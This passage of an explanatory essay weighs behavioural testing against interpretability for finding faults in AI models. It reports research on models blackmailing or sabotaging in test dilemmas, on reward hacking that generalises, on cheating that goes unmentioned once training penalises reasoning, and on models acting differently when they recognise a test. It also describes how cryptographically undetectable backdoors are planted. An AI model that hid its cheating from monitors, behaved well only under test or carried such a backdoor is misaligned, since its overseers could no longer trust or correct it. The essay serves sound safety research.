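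Some failures may not be mistakes in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples, such as the altered panda that a network classified as a gibbon, to patterns in the data that predict the right answer well but are easy to disturb. In one of their experiments, summarised in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), they trained new networks only on altered pictures, each with the label that the attack had aimed for. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, but the networks still classified ordinary photographs well. They must have learned to do this from the patterns the attack had added, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs.

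In the other experiment, the team removed these patterns from the training images. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. If the network is using real information, a tester may learn little from another thousand adversarial images beyond what the first ten showed.

That counts against judging a test by how many failures it finds, but it doesn't obviously help the people who study a model's internals. Someone who traced the cause through the weights might find a working detector for a useful pattern, with nothing to correct. Ilyas and colleagues also consider the patterns incomprehensible to people. This may be too strong, because in another experiment people guessed the computer's label more often than chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

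Not every adversarial example fits this explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are weaknesses specific to one set of weights. These are more like software bugs, and counting them might be more informative if testers could reliably tell them apart from the rest.

### Repairs that change other behaviour

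A programmer can fix cb's overflow by adding one comparison to the loop, without changing the rest of the program. To fix a model, developers usually train it further, which adjusts many of its weights at once.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained models on tens of thousands of generated dilemmas resembling their tests. Each dilemma gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The table shows how often models misbehaved, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

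| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, in a larger amount | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

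Training a model on dilemmas similar to the tests improved its results on them but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A compiler vendor who fixed bugs only until a known set of programs passed would have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

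The advice data did better. The AI in those conversations faces no dilemma of its own, yet the training transferred to the tests, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Software patches don't transfer this way, since fixing one overflow doesn't remove flaws elsewhere in the program.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one task to another. According to *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm also cheated more on tasks where it did serious harm, with the rate of successful cheating rising from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

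In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a penalty meant to reduce cheating had an unwanted effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage. Google examined a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the penalty also acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61%. But features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of all cheating, silent cheating roughly quadrupled:

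1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating appeared in the model's reasoning about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the mentions to stop in the other run.

These results favour examining a model's internals, because a model can pass the tests that guided its repair and still have the underlying fault. The Gemini result also suggests a risk for interpretability research. Written reasoning was a useful view of the model until training acted on it, and training a model against an interpretability tool's alarms might likewise teach it to avoid setting them off. Some repairs do work beyond the tests that guided them. When Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that reduce deception, the best method also made the model safer in a separate audit with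 Petri, the red-teaming tool, and worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

### Models that recognise a test

Most programs behave the same whether or not anyone is testing them. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known exception. Their software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running, and then switched the pollution controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that, on the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

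Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose. A model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and an inspector would have no line of code to find. In that case, the 3/*n* bound does not apply to real use. This is perhaps the strongest argument for looking inside models. When Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and suppressed the model's recognition of tests, some misbehaviour returned.

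It is hard to measure how often current models recognise a test. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* measures this as the share of replies in which an automatic rater judges that the model was aware of being evaluated. This method can miss a model that recognises a test without saying so, and can count a passing remark as recognition. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), a post by someone who builds alignment tests full time, argues that the most advanced models are not especially aware of evaluation, and that people mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness.

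To judge whether a model's behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its behaviour in real conversations, evaluators need to know how often it mentions a possible test in both settings. Suppose it does so in 60% of tests and 55% of real conversations. Its suspicion hardly distinguishes the two, so its behaviour in tests may still be a fair guide. If the second figure were 1%, the same 60% would be a serious problem.

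An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated their dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way it expected an AI in such a story to act. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Behavioural testing exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating without anyone having to read the code. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. More realistic tests may work for models too, but a test of whether a model would help with an attack can't be fully realistic without real victims.

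### Weights that nobody wrote to be read

Programmers choose names, write comments and divide code into functions so that other people can follow it, but training does none of this for a model's weights. This favours behavioural testing, because human comprehension, which found the design flaws in Condor and the Windows registry, is much harder to apply to a model.

Cryptography sets a firmer limit on what inspection can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the classifier give whatever answer the company chooses.

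The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any model. The company that trains the model adds a check that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. Producing a valid signature requires a secret key, so no feasible amount of testing would find an input that triggers the backdoor. The same trick works in an ordinary program. Someone who could read the code would see the signature check, so this result favours inspection over testing.

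The second construction also defeats inspection, but only for certain learning methods. These methods fill part of the network with random numbers that training never changes, and training adjusts only how the model combines the results. The company follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with specially chosen ones that look random. Even someone with the weights, the design and all the training data can't feasibly tell the resulting model from one that uses truly random numbers.

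Both proofs assume, as most modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. The second also requires a dishonest trainer who controls the randomness, and a learning method much simpler than the one that produces large language models. It doesn't show that accidental flaws are hidden this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through corrupted training data lack this protection. It also cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing a backdoor without detecting it, which would make understanding the backdoor unnecessary.

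An explanation of a network might be useful even if no person could read it. *Competing with sampling*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes explanations, written in a formal language, that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how often the network behaves in a given way. ARC describes its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Software auditors don't normally use this kind of understanding, and one way to judge it is by whether its estimates are better than those from ordinary testing.

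### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

For a widely used model, the 3/*n* bound is often too loose to help much. If 900 test prompts produce no failure, the bound still allows 300 failures in 90,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues get more information from the same tests by measuring how close each prompt came to failing. For some behaviours, they can calculate a prompt's elicitation probability from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, without waiting for a bad answer. They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. In their forecasting rule, the logarithm of this probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten. Here is an invented example with a factor of 0.75:

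| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

To test the rule, they generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings for the riskiest single prompt, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50. But only 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

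This strengthens the case for behavioural testing, because the forecasts use the model's output probabilities and require no account of how it works. However, the test prompts must come from the same source as the prompts in real use. The team limited its claims to attackers who don't adapt, so the forecasts don't cover an attacker who studies the model and invents a new kind of prompt.

Producing examples of rare misbehaviour is a separate problem. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic transcripts in which a given model shows a given behaviour, such as profanity or switching languages. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until it has real examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. The baseline needs some examples first, so it is of little help with a behaviour that nobody can find by sampling.

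In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways of using a model's internals to estimate the probability of a rare output. They tested small language models of one to four layers, using output words that random inputs would produce between once in 100,000 tries and once in a billion. Each method could run the model up to 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton ran it about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities.

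One type of method, importance sampling, uses gradients to search for inputs that cause the rare output, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than normal, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The other type, activation extrapolation, extrapolates from the model's internal activity on real samples instead of searching for such inputs. The better version splits the activity on each sample into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output.

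Searching for inputs and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and searching did best. This favours gradient-guided search, which needs no explanation of the internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input and gives an estimate of zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts of the activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

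Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash (SHA-256) of its input. No practical search would find an input that produces a particular hash. But anyone who knows that the model calculates a hash can treat the output as random and estimate the probability of getting that hash as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Wu and Hilton hope to use such estimates on models that behave well only when they recognise a test. A researcher would choose a range of inputs wide enough to include, with some tiny probability, anything the model might meet in real use, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action. Their experiments are far from this, since each "behaviour" was a single word. For a behaviour such as writing faulty code, they suggest having another model judge whether it occurred, which again relies on a judge that can err.

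ARC has since turned to simpler networks, where it has a clear result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The method starts with a mathematical description of all the inputs, including their average, their spread and how far they depart from a bell curve. It then uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes this description, without running the network on any sample input.

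On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of the new method had a mean squared error about 10 to 100 times lower than sampling for the same amount of computing. The advantage was greatest for rare events. With enough computing for about 5,700 samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,700.

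This is the best evidence so far that an account of a network's internals can reveal something about rare behaviour that testing can't. But it comes from networks with random weights, which nobody uses. The most detailed versions of the method also did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers, and the method requires inputs that follow a known formula, which users' prompts don't.

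Wu and colleagues make what they call a bold conjecture that some method based on a network's mechanisms can always match sampling, as long as it also has a record of how training produced the weights. If this is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The problem remains open for trained networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the plan to find explanations of their behaviour and use them to detect misalignment "an ambitious bet".
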